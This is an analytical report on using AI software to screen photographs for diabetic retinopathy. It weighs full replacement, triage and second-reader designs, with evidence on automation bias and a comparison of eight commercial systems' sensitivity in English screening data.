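| Software, then human reader | Up to 7 days | 103 | 12 (11.7%) |
| Software alone | Within 48 hours | 279 | 99 (35.5%) |

Follow-up was about three times as high with software alone as with human readers only. When a human reader was added to the software, follow-up was no higher than with human readers only. Dow, Chen and colleagues suggest that the shorter wait may be the reason. Supporters of full replacement predict this pattern, but several other things could have produced it.

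The patients were not randomised, and the workflows did not all run at the same time. Human readers graded the photographs for the first 18 months, before IDx-DR was introduced. That period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people avoided clinics. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers also thought that other changes, such as efforts to improve the photographs, had probably affected the programme's results.

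The groups may also have differed. All 279 patients in the software group had tested positive, but the 117 in the human group probably include many with ungradable photographs, who have less reason to see a specialist than someone with a positive result. Dow, Khan and colleagues report that readers in the human phase found more-than-mild retinopathy at 5.1% of visits. At that rate, finding 117 positive patients would take about 2,300 visits, more than the number of people in the whole study.

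The three-way comparison also counts only visits to the university's eye institute. When Dow, Chen and colleagues counted visits to any ophthalmologist within 90 days, 69.2% of the software-only group had followed up, about twice the share in the table. Of the patients who followed up and answered a telephone survey, 70.5% had gone where their primary care clinic sent them. If clinics changed where they sent people between phases, the table's figures would change even if patients were no more willing to go.

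Bhavsar, Minerd and Piri (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program [Letter]*, add that some participants came from endocrinology clinics, which treat more advanced diabetes and might refer patients to an eye doctor whatever the software found. They also note that some patients who stayed away did not understand why they should go, and a faster result would not fix that without an explanation.

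This kind of comparison can show that software-only screening works in ordinary clinics and that follow-up was higher while it was in use. It cannot establish how much of the increase came from faster results, and it did not test same-visit results, because the software-only workflow allowed up to 48 hours. The Rwandan trial, where the gain was much smaller, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

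In the Bay Area data, IDx-DR alone had a specificity of 60.3% against an in-person examination. Dow, Khan and colleagues calculated that having a specialist check the positives would raise this to 98.2% and leave sensitivity at 95.5%. But they also describe five patients whose disease the software and the examination both found and the human readers missed. A reader with the power to cancel referrals would have cancelled those five, so it is hard to see how sensitivity would stay the same. The check removes many needless referrals, but it probably also cancels some necessary ones.

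### Where the argument holds

The case for full replacement is strongest where a clinic has no timely access to a grader but patients can reach treatment. But countries short of graders are often short of ophthalmologists too, and autonomous grading sends them every positive and every ungradable patient. The Retinal Physician review warns that screening without a working referral route can find sight-threatening disease that no one can treat in time. It restates the long-standing rule that a health service should have facilities for diagnosis and treatment before it starts to screen.

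Poor conditions also affect the software. In a Thai programme that screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026). Yet the Retinal Physician review reports that bad lighting and weak internet connections disrupted the work, and that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. These "ungradable" results are of little use to a clinic without a specialist nearby.

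Even so, if no one will read a patient's photographs, an imperfect reading by software and a route to treatment are better than nothing. Requiring a human check does not protect patients if no one carries it out.

The argument is much weaker in a country like England. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers thought that screening rates rose in American clinics because the software added capacity, which the British programmes already have. According to the Retinal Physician review, England photographed 82.7% of the people it invited in 2017–18. The rest did not attend, and changing who reads the photographs would not bring them in.

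Moving the camera to general practices might get more patients screened on time. Denmark's health system is well staffed, but 36% of its patients with type 2 diabetes missed their recommended screening interval in 2023, according to *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. Most of these patients see a general practitioner for their diabetes and must visit an ophthalmologist separately for screening. The Danish study *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) argues for photographing them at the general practice and having software read the images. This is a good reason to use software even in a well-staffed health system, but the practice could use it for triage rather than full replacement.

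Triage already provides much of the speed that supporters of replacement want. A programme could give cleared patients their result before they left, whether or not people graded the remaining images. Full replacement would speed up only the positive and ungradable results, and it would lead to more false referrals.

US authorisations also fit such a programme poorly. They cover only people without known retinopathy, but about a third of people with diabetes in the UK have some retinopathy, and many of them attend routine screening with background changes. A UK service that kept to the US conditions would still need human graders for these patients.

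Countries with established programmes have generally kept human graders. The Retinal Physician review describes Singapore's use of its own software, SELENA+, as semi-automated triage, but according to an undated report in ADA Meeting News, the programme still graded entirely by hand and planned to combine software with human graders. The review recommends software as a first pass before human grading in established programmes. Cleland, who works on eye health in poorer countries, thinks it "very unlikely" that software will completely replace graders in the near future.

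If a programme has graders but its results are slow, the sensible response is to have a grader read the software's positives the same day. No trial has compared this arrangement with software alone. Such a trial would show whether removing the human reader still benefits patients when results arrive the same day either way.

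## The case for a human reading every image

Triage and full replacement both send some patients home without anyone having looked at their photographs. Supporters of using software only as a second reader object to this. They argue that a person and a program make different mistakes, so the two together should miss less than either would alone. No patient would get an all-clear based only on software, and a person would remain responsible for every result.

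The case for human responsibility rests partly on principle. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats having a human reader as an ethical commitment and cites a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". This principle is met only if a person makes the decision. A grader who just glances at the software's result and confirms it is answerable for a judgement the software made, regardless of the confirmation's legal weight.

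### Three versions of the second reader

In *independent reading*, a person and the software each grade the images without seeing the other's result, and another person settles disagreements. England's primary and secondary graders already work much like this.

In *assisted reading*, the software shows its result while the person reads the image, and the person decides. There is no separate second opinion, so there are no disagreements to arbitrate.

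In *re-reading of normals*, a person grades first, and the software then reads only the sets that the person called normal. Any set it flags goes back to a person for another look. The software can add a positive but can never cancel one.

### The arithmetic of two readers

Suppose that a positive from either reader is enough to make the result positive. Disease then escapes only if both readers miss it. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂ and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same patient is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), which gives:

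combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

If two readers each detect 90% of cases and their misses are independent, together they detect 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. Of 100 patients with disease, the first reader misses 10, and the second catches nine of those.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a photograph that is hard for one reader is often hard for the other. Suppose that cataracts blur the photographs of six of the 100 patients so badly that no reader could see the disease. Each reader still has a sensitivity of 90%, missing those six and four of the other 94. The second reader can catch only the four, so the pair misses just over six patients and the combined sensitivity is about 94%. The benefit of a second reader depends on how well it does on the patients the first one missed, and its overall sensitivity may be a poor guide to that.

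A second reader also adds false alarms if a positive from either reader counts. The combined specificity is then the product of the two specificities, so two readers at 90% have a joint specificity of only 81%. Sending disagreements to an arbitrator removes most of these false alarms, because the result becomes a majority vote among three readers. The table gives averages for 1,000 patients, 100 of them with disease, when every reader has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The false-alarm figures are calculated on the assumption that readers' errors are independent.

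| | Missed disease, independent errors | Missed disease, six cases hidden from everyone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Two readers, either positive counts | 1 | 6.2 | 171 |
| Two readers and an arbitrator | 2.8 | 6.5 | 25 |

Arbitration slightly reduces the extra sensitivity, because the arbitrator sometimes sides with the reader who missed the disease. It also adds work, because the two readers disagree about 180 of the 1,000 patients if their errors are independent.

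On the same assumptions, using software to choose which normal results a second grader re-reads looks efficient. The human reader calls 820 patients normal, 10 of them wrongly. The software flags 90 of the 820, including nine of the 10 with disease. A random 10% check, like England's, would send 82 sets of images to a second grader and find one case on average. The advantage is smaller with a less specific program. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* reports that the EyeArt software in Oslo had a specificity of 83.0% for referable disease, measured against a team's consensus grading. At that rate, a second grader would have about 147 sets to look at. A programme would also need to keep some random checks, since re-reading only the flagged sets cannot reveal disease that the person and the software both miss.

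People seem to notice bad photographs that software can overlook. In the Danish general-practice study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, human quality controllers judged 68 images (18.6%) ungradable, while the software accepted them all. The software missed five of the 19 cases of retinopathy that human graders found, and two of those five were in patients whose photographs the controllers had rejected. A reader who recognises a bad photograph can send the patient for another examination even without seeing any disease.

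### Independent reading on stored photographs

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested independent reading on 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had each labelled every image without seeing the software's output or one another's labels. The team then worked out what would have happened if two specialists had read each image and the third had settled disagreements, and if software had replaced one of the first two. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

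For retinopathy that warranted referral, the all-human arrangement had a sensitivity of 97.4%. When software took one of the human places, sensitivity was between 95.9% and 96.8%, depending on which specialists took part. Specificity was at least 99.9% in every arrangement. None of the three differences in sensitivity was statistically significant, but all favoured the all-human arrangement and two came close to significance (p = 0.065 and 0.077). They amount to between three and eight more misses among 538 diseased images. The comparison may have been biased towards the all-human arrangement, because the specialists' own labels helped to determine the correct answers.

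The software and the specialists also often missed the same diseased images. Working alone, the software missed 37, and the specialists corrected only 17 to 20 of them. Both specialists had to see the disease for the majority to overrule the software. If each had caught 90% of cases, independently of the software and of each other, they would have corrected about 30. The specialists were much better at removing false alarms, correcting 65 to 70 of the software's 72.

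The same four researchers used the same photographs to examine triage in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The software cleared every image it classified as negative, and one specialist read the rest. The specialists' average sensitivity for retinopathy fell from 91.7% when they read everything to 88.4% with triage. For each of the three specialists, the software had cleared 15 diseased images that the specialist had identified correctly. This directly supports the claim that patients lose something when no one looks at their images. However, the readers were retina specialists working from hospital photographs, and a screening programme's primary graders might have caught fewer of the 15.

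### Reading with the software's result in view

Assisted reading has a longer experimental record. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 images. The readers worked without help, with the software's scores for each grade of disease, or with those scores and a heatmap of the image areas that most influenced the scores. The table shows the average results for moderate or worse retinopathy.

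| What the readers saw | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Photograph and scores | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Photograph, scores and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 cases, the scores would help a reader find eight more cases but would add four or five false alarms. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* reports that general ophthalmologists improved to about the software's accuracy and retina specialists exceeded it. The heatmaps had benefits but made readers less accurate on patients who had no retinopathy. A plausible reason is that readers expect to find something in a highlighted patch.

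One image from the experiment suggests why scores may be better than a bare yes or no. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a patient who had moderate disease, although the software's highest score was for no disease. Two of three unaided readers also called the image normal. All three readers who saw the scores graded it correctly, perhaps because a smaller score for moderate disease gave them a reason to look again, which a result of "no disease" alone would not have done.

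In a more recent study of harder cases, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six ophthalmologists sets of 60 images, split equally between no retinopathy, mild disease and moderate disease. Unaided, the readers correctly cleared 56.7% of the healthy images, and seeing the software's prediction raised this to 84.2%. They recognised 48.3% of the mild cases unaided, 61.7% with the prediction, and 73.3% when the software also drew boxes around suspicious areas. Only the gain with the boxes was significant for mild disease, and recognition of moderate cases did not change significantly. Three of the six readers were also authors, and results from a set with so many borderline images are weak evidence of performance in an ordinary clinic.

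Doctors outside ophthalmology may have more to gain from software, and also more to lose. *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* reports that the average accuracy of four such doctors across several retinal diseases rose from 43.9% to 64.7% with software. In total, their answers changed from wrong to right 751 times and from right to wrong 189 times, or about one new error for every four corrected.

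### What wrong suggestions do

Averages like these depend on how often the software is right. *Anchoring* is a reader's tendency to be drawn towards a result they have already seen, and *automation bias* is the related habit of accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Both matter most on the images the software gets wrong, which are the reason for having a second reader.

Djoumessi and colleagues looked for this effect using software that was wrong, by design, about 15 of the 60 images in each set. They found no significant change in the readers' accuracy on those images. That is mildly reassuring, but six readers and 15 images make only 90 readings per condition, too few to rule out a moderate harm.

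Experiments on other kinds of image have found large effects:

- In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* (2025), researchers deliberately gave ophthalmologists misleading suggestions about the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Accuracy among those who did not specialise in the cornea fell from 54.5% to 31.6%. The suggestions did not mislead corneal specialists.
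- Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.
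- In a 2026 study of 60 mammograms, the median sensitivity of radiologists dropped by 32 percentage points when the software wrongly indicated no cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers' fixation rates fell too, which suggests that they searched less closely.

These figures overstate the harm to expect in a screening clinic, because the researchers chose cases to include many errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports 14 false negatives and 14 false positives among the 60 cases. Retinopathy grading also relies more on counting distinct features than mammography does, which may give readers a firmer basis for their own judgment. But graders have little reason to keep checking a program that is nearly always right.

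Anchoring undermines the double-reading formula because it makes the reader and the program share errors. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 90% alone, but a correct flag from the program raises the reader's sensitivity to 97%, while a wrong all-clear lowers it by 32 points, to 58%. The reader's overall sensitivity is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 58%, or about 93%. That is better than 90%, but well below the 99% the pair would reach if they read independently and either positive counted.

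### Keeping the reader masked

The obvious protection is to *mask* the reader by hiding the software's result until the reader has graded the images. England already uses masking between its primary and secondary graders. Macdonald and colleagues think masked graders might perform as they do now, but graders who can see the results of software that raises many false alarms might raise more themselves. The team, which includes members of the UK National Screening Committee, says that anchoring "should be evaluated" because it could weaken the assumption that human graders will overturn the software's false alarms.

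Hiding the software's result from graders works better when a person reads every patient's images. Under triage, nearly all the patients who reach a grader are there because the software flagged them, so the grader can usually guess the hidden result. If every patient goes to a grader, the grader can't tell from receiving a set of images what the software found. Re-reading of normals loses this advantage at its last step, when a person looks again at the sets the software flagged, unless the programme mixes in randomly chosen sets.

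Hiding the software's result at first is not enough if the reader can revise the grade after seeing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found a 7% rate of automation bias, measured as cases in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance. Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader confirm a grade before seeing any other result, and that the programme store the grades from before and after disclosure. The programme could then check whether revisions were correcting errors or introducing them.

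Arbitrators also need protection from anchoring, since in England they see both earlier grades. A programme could show them the two grades without indicating which one came from the software. It could also test for anchoring by secretly altering some of the software's retinopathy grades on stored photographs, at no risk to patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment, in which investigators secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, a change small enough to be plausible.

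### Whether a second reader saves any work

The main objection to having a human read every image is that it saves little or no labour. The programme pays for software as well as graders. Many services turn to software because they are short of readers. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring, reports that Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for close to 700,000 patients in 2018. Asking them to read images unaided first uses the time the software was supposed to free.

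Supporters of double reading reply that software can take over one of the two human readings. In the Seoul comparison, people read each retinopathy image 1.02 times on average when software replaced one reader and just over twice when it didn't, so the human work fell by almost half. Baek and colleagues think this is most useful where two people routinely read every image, such as in research reading centres and clinical trials.

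Most normal sets in England have only one human reading, which limits how much work software could save by taking over the secondary readings. At the North East London rate of retinopathy, 100 visits lead to 100 primary readings and roughly 41 secondary ones, made up of 35 for the abnormal sets and about six for the 10% sample. Software that did all the secondary readings would save at most 41 of these 141 readings, before counting any extra arbitration. A perfectly specific filter would remove 65 primary readings, and real filters would remove fewer. Triage in Seoul saved far more than double reading did, because specialists had to read only 7% to 8% of the images, but it was also the arrangement that lost 15 correctly identified cases per specialist.

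Software might instead make each reading quicker, but the evidence conflicts. Sayres and colleagues found that assistance lengthened grading, although readers sped up with practice. Djoumessi and colleagues found that boxes around suspicious areas cut the average time from 15.2 seconds to 11.7, while the prediction alone saved no time. Speeding up reading this way requires the grader to see the software's output, so a programme cannot do it while keeping the grader masked.

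For a programme like England's, then, the labour objection is largely right about independent and assisted reading. It is weaker against re-reading of normals. If the software is specific enough, this approach could require about as many second readings as the programme already does for its random sample. It would not relieve the shortage of graders, but it would direct their second readings to the patients most likely to need them.

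## Missed sight-threatening disease

In every design except the second reader, the safety of patients the software clears depends on how often it misses disease. The best evidence for England comes from a comparison of eight commercial systems on the same patients.

### Eight systems on the same photographs

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested the eight systems on every screening encounter in North East London in 2021 and 2022. These 202,886 encounters involved 126,365 people and about 1.2 million images. The manufacturers could not see the human grades, and none had developed its software on these images.

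The researchers invited 25 manufacturers, but some, including the makers of IDx-DR and Scotland's iGradingM, did not take part. One reason for withdrawal was a lack of confidence that the software would do well on these data (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025, *Supplementary appendix*), so the eight systems may be better than the market as a whole.

An encounter counted as flagged if the software found any retinopathy or could not assess the images. The reference standard was the final human grade in the worse eye. Of the 201,438 encounters with complete grading, 24,479 had referable disease. The table shows the percentage of encounters that each system flagged.

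| System | All referable disease | R1M1 | R2 | R3 | No retinopathy (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 61.4 |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 13.2 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 38.9 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 8.6 |
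| MONA | 84.2 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 4.3 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 18.2 |

The systems had similar sensitivities for severe disease, at 96.7% to 99.8% for R2 and 95.8% to 99.5% for R3. Their sensitivities for all referable disease varied more, from 83.7% to 98.7%, almost entirely because of R1M1, which is mild retinopathy with signs of maculopathy. R1M1 accounted for 18,620 of the 24,479 referable cases and, based on the percentages in the table, 94% to 97% of each system's misses. Retmarker, for example, missed about 4,000 referable cases, of which roughly 3,800 were R1M1, 130 were R2 and 45 were R3. EyeArt missed about 430, all but about 20 of them R1M1.

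R1M1 is hard to detect because there may be very little to see. When the grade rests on a single microaneurysm and a poor eye-chart result, software that reads only photographs cannot tell the patient from one with harmless background changes. Several of the systems cleared about half the patients with background changes alone, so they could clear some of these R1M1 patients too. Human graders also find mild disease difficult. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier work in which human graders missed 11% of R1 cases and 2% to 4% of referable ones.

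Among the severe cases, all eight systems did worse when the macula looked healthy. OphtAI flagged 98.2% of proliferative cases with maculopathy but 92.5% of those without it. Retmarker flagged 99.1% of R2 cases with maculopathy and 89.9% of those without.

The choice of threshold explains some of the differences between systems. MONA raised very few false alarms but missed nearly a sixth of referable disease, while NEC missed almost none and flagged most healthy people. DRISTi, however, missed more disease than EyeArt and also raised more false alarms. Changing its threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

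Six of the manufacturers supplied a second threshold, designed to detect more severe disease. The appendix reports results for NEC at this threshold in people with type 2 diabetes, who accounted for 93% of encounters. This analysis also flagged anyone with poor eyesight. Together, NEC and the eyesight rule still detected 96.0% of referable cases and flagged 51.4% of people without referable disease. At the first threshold, the same combination flagged 73.1% of people without referable disease across all types of diabetes. A programme that buys NEC therefore has some room to reduce false alarms before it misses more disease than a human grader would.

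### Patients on whom the software does worse

Software can miss disease more often in some groups of patients than its average suggests. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of referable cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. MONA flagged 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. EyeArt varied much less, from 97.5% to 99.2% across all ethnic and age groups.

These differences also came mainly from R1M1. For R2 and R3, a system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, but by up to seven points between age groups. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found that EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC matched human graders on referable disease in every ethnic and age group.

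The sensitivities in the table exclude 5,622 encounters that human graders found ungradable, although clearing these patients would also be a mistake. Rudnicka and colleagues give each system's sensitivity with and without these encounters, so the share it flagged can be calculated. EyeArt flagged about 96%, NEC 84%, EyeCheckup AI 77% and MONA only 36%. On these figures, MONA would have cleared about 3,600 sets of photographs that human graders considered too poor to judge.

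### An earlier test at three English centres

*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) tested EyeArt version 2.1 on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire. The software flagged all 462 cases of R2 and R3 but missed 17 of 1,001 cases of R1M1. It also cleared 78 of the 739 ungradable image sets. Its sensitivity was 95.7% when all ungradable sets were counted as referable.

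The software detected all 462 severe cases, but it could still miss others. Only 172 of those cases were proliferative, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to that grade ran from 97.9% to 100%. In the later comparison, version 3.0.0 missed about 12 of 1,978 proliferative cases (0.6%). The versions and patients differ, but that miss rate is well below the 2.1% upper limit implied by the earlier interval.

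Heydon and colleagues also found that EyeArt flagged 93.3% of patients with background retinopathy in South East London but 83.7% in Gloucestershire, where patients were older on average and fewer were Black or Asian. The eight-system comparison took place in a single programme, so its figures may differ elsewhere.

### The human benchmark

For comparison, Rudnicka and colleagues looked at how primary graders classified the same patients. The graders called 94.6% of referable cases referable, including 95.4% of R2 and 95.8% of R3.

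To check whether the North East London graders were typical, the researchers also examined every encounter there and in South East London between March 2014 and December 2022 that had a final grade of active proliferative disease (R3A). Primary graders had marked 5,567 of the 5,773 encounters (96.4%) as referable, and the two centres differed by less than half a percentage point. The share fell from 99.4% in patients under 30 to 91.7% in those aged 75 or over. Older patients are more likely to have cataracts or small pupils, which make photographs harder for both people and software to grade.

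All eight systems flagged at least as large a share of R2 and R3 cases as the primary graders called referable. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore conclude that systems of this standard can safely triage patients. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers agree about R2 and R3. But when they compared the systems with graders on all referable disease, only EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC did as well as the graders. The other five fell between five and eleven percentage points short, mainly because of R1M1.

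Both groups therefore accept the same results but disagree about how much R1M1 should count. The reviewers' test is better for choosing a system, because maculopathy can destroy central vision and a programme has little reason to accept a system that often misses it when three others do not.

### Two problems with the comparison

A software system succeeded if it found any retinopathy, whereas a grader had to call the disease referable. If a primary grader mistakes R2 for R1, the photographs still go to a secondary grader, who may correct the error. The patient misses this second check only if the primary grader sees no retinopathy.

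Rudnicka and colleagues also report that primary graders saw at least some retinopathy in 99.4% of R2 cases and 98.4% of R3 cases, a measure closer to what the software had to do. Only EyeArt and NEC did better on both grades. EyeCheckup AI was slightly better on R2 and slightly worse on R3. By this measure, the claim that all eight systems match human graders on severe disease is too generous.

The reference standard, by contrast, favours the primary graders. Outside the 10% sample, a primary grader's verdict of no retinopathy becomes the final grade, so it counts as correct by definition. If the grader misses disease that the software flags, the study records a false alarm for the software and no error for the grader.

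By a rough calculation, this effect could mean that the graders' true figure is about 94% rather than 99.4%. The 99.4% implies that primary graders saw no retinopathy in about 23 of the 3,881 R2 cases. If all 23 were found through the 10% sample, there were about 230 such cases in total, and most of them are still recorded as healthy eyes. The 94% is close to a worst case, because graders may have marked some of the 23 ungradable, which also leads to another look.

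If the bias is small, only EyeArt and NEC are clearly as safe as the person they would replace, but if it is near the worst case, all eight systems may be safer on R2. Measuring the bias would require a second human reading of a large random sample of the sets that primary graders cleared.

### Flagging poor eyesight as well

A programme can catch some of the software's misses by using visual acuity, which staff already measure for every patient. Rudnicka and colleagues tested a rule that sends patients to a human grader if the software flags them or if their acuity is 6/12 or worse. A patient with 6/12 acuity must stand six metres from a chart to read what a person with normal sight can read from twelve.

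Rudnicka and colleagues report in their appendix that the rule raised sensitivity for referable disease from 84.2% to 88.1% for MONA, from 83.7% to 86.9% for Retmarker, and from 98.2% to 98.7% for EyeArt, which had little room to improve. Nearly all of the improvement was in R1M1, as one would expect if some patients have that grade because of poor sight combined with a faint mark near the macula.

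The rule helps patients with ungradable photographs more. A cataract clouds both the photograph and the patient's view, so many of these patients also read the chart badly. The rule raises the share of ungradable encounters that go to a human grader under MONA from about 36% to about 80%.

As a result, more patients need human grading. The share of encounters flagged rises from 22.8% to 35.1% with MONA and from 48.5% to 53.9% with EyeArt. The extra grading seems reasonable for a safeguard that does not depend on reading the photographs. But about 77% of patients with referable disease have acuity better than 6/12, which is possible even with proliferative retinopathy, so the safeguard cannot protect them.

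### What happened to the patients the software missed

Human graders had already assessed these patients, so Rudnicka and colleagues could count hospital referrals among those who had referable disease and good acuity but whom the software would have sent home. The table shows the referrals for retinopathy alongside the number of such patients, estimated from each system's sensitivity with the acuity rule.

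| System | Referable cases missed, good acuity (estimate) | Urgent referrals | Other referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 240 | 4 | 6 |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 320 | 5 | 6 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 780 | 13 | 20 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 1,860 | 24 | 35 |
| Remidio | 2,450 | 17 | 43 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 2,570 | 7 | 50 |
| MONA | 2,910 | 18 | 52 |
| Retmarker | 3,210 | 21 | 56 |

The article gives the range of urgent referrals as five to 24, but the appendix shows four for NEC. The article converts this range to 0.03% to 0.13% of 18,887 cases, which the appendix describes as cases that the software had cleared. But the number is the same for all eight systems, so it must be every referable case with good acuity, including those that the software caught. Among the cases that each system missed, between 2% and 4% led to a hospital referral for retinopathy.

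This is reassuring about most of the misses. Few of these patients needed hospital care at that point, and most went to a local clinic for more photographs after one, three or six months. If software had cleared them, they would have waited at least a year instead.

The missed urgent referrals are more worrying. Of the 109 missed across the eight systems, 102 were for proliferative disease (R3). A system's overall sensitivity is a poor guide to how many urgent cases it misses. DRISTi missed more referable disease than OphtAI but only seven urgent referrals, compared with 24 for OphtAI. It also missed fewer urgent referrals than EyeCheckup AI, which passed the reviewers' test when DRISTi did not. A programme should therefore set separate minimum sensitivities for referable disease and for R3.

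These counts also assume the programme uses the acuity rule, because they leave out everyone with acuity of 6/12 or worse. Only 1,040 of the 1,978 proliferative cases were in the good-acuity group. Without the rule, software would presumably clear some of the others too and delay more urgent referrals.

### How human review changes the number of misses

Once software has flagged a patient, a person can still decide that there is no referable disease. A patient with disease reaches care only if both the software and the human graders recognise it, so:

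pathway sensitivity = software sensitivity × human sensitivity among flagged patients

In triage, human graders review only the patients whom the software flags. They may wrongly clear some of these patients, and they cannot find disease in those the software has already cleared, so the pathway can never be more sensitive than the software alone.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 1,200 of them have referable disease (12%, roughly the rate in North East London). The software has EyeArt's sensitivity of 98.2%, and each human grader independently recognises 95% of referable cases. Primary graders always notice at least some retinopathy in these patients, so a secondary grader also reads their photographs. The table shows how many of the 1,200 would return to routine screening.

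| Design | Referable cases missed |
|---|---|
| Human grading today | 9 |
| Filter role | 30 |
| Primary-grader role, or a human check of positives | 81 |
| Autonomous grading | 22 |

The software misses 22 people in each of the last three rows. When it acts as a filter, the human pathway stays intact, and the two graders and arbitrator miss only a few more. When it acts as the primary grader, a single secondary grader can send a flagged patient back to routine screening, and misses about 59 more. The reviewer in a human check of positives can do the same. In this example, where one person can overrule the software, most of the missed disease comes from that person rather than from the software.

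Real figures would differ. Graders often struggle with the same photographs, so human grading today probably misses more than nine. If the software misses all the patients whom people would have missed anyway, the filter's total could be as low as 22. A secondary grader who knows the software has flagged a patient may also look harder and find more than 95% of cases.

The example still shows a weakness in the 2024 English proposal. More sensitive software would do little to reduce the number of missed patients from 81, because most are missed after the software has flagged them. Software that returned full grades would help more, because it would allow arbitration.

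Fleming and colleagues measured both stages in Scotland, in a quality-assurance test of iGradingM that used unusually difficult images. According to counts reported by the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers, the software flagged 542 of the 583 images that showed retinopathy or were ungradable. After up to three levels of human grading, 541 of those 542 still had a positive result. The graders also cleared 45 of the software's 61 false alarms.

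In Scotland, the software accounted for nearly all of the missed disease, and human review removed false alarms while missing very little more. But this test covered only whether an image showed any retinopathy, so it does not measure how often graders downgraded R2 to R1, the error that caused the 59 missed patients in the example.

### What a 10% sample can find

In the example, if graders checked a random 10% of the sets the software clears, they would see about two of the 22 people whose disease it misses. EyeArt clears just over half of all encounters, so graders would read more than 500 sets to find those two, and about 20 people would still get a false all-clear.

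The number of misses depends on how common the disease is. The 12% rate may be high for a routine clinic, because the North East London data covered every screening pathway, including surveillance clinics that photograph high-risk patients several times a year. Heydon and colleagues found referable disease in only 4.8% of the episodes they studied. At that rate the software would miss about nine people in 10,000, and the sample would contain about one of them.

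The sample is more useful for noticing that a system has got worse. A programme the size of North East London has about 100,000 encounters a year, so its sample should contain about two referable cases a month. If a software update cut sensitivity to 90%, the number would rise to about ten a month. Staff would notice within a month or two and could recall the patients whom the new version had cleared.

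This would not work nearly as well for proliferative disease, which is much rarer. At EyeArt's sensitivity for R3, the software would miss about six cases a year in a programme of this size, and the sample would contain one of them roughly every 20 months. If sensitivity fell to 95%, the software would miss about 50 a year, but the sample would contain only five of them. It could take most of a year to be sure anything was wrong.

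A larger sample would help in proportion to its size. The programme could also choose the sets less randomly, for example by taking more from older patients or from those whose scores fell just below the software's threshold. Before using any update, it should test the new version on a stored collection of known R3 cases. This would reveal a loss of sensitivity within hours, before patients are harmed.

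### Whether the next screening catches the miss

A patient whose disease is missed has another chance of detection at the next appointment. But the interval between appointments lengthens to two years after two negative results, and a false all-clear counts as one of them. Someone who had a normal result last time could therefore wait two years after a single miss. If the software missed disease at two successive annual appointments, the patient would go three years from the first of them before being photographed again.

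The next appointment helps less if the software tends to miss the same patients again. If misses were pure chance, software with a sensitivity of 98.2% would probably catch all 22 missed patients next time. But if something about a patient's eye caused the miss, such as an unusual pattern of damage or a persistent haze, the software might well miss the disease again.

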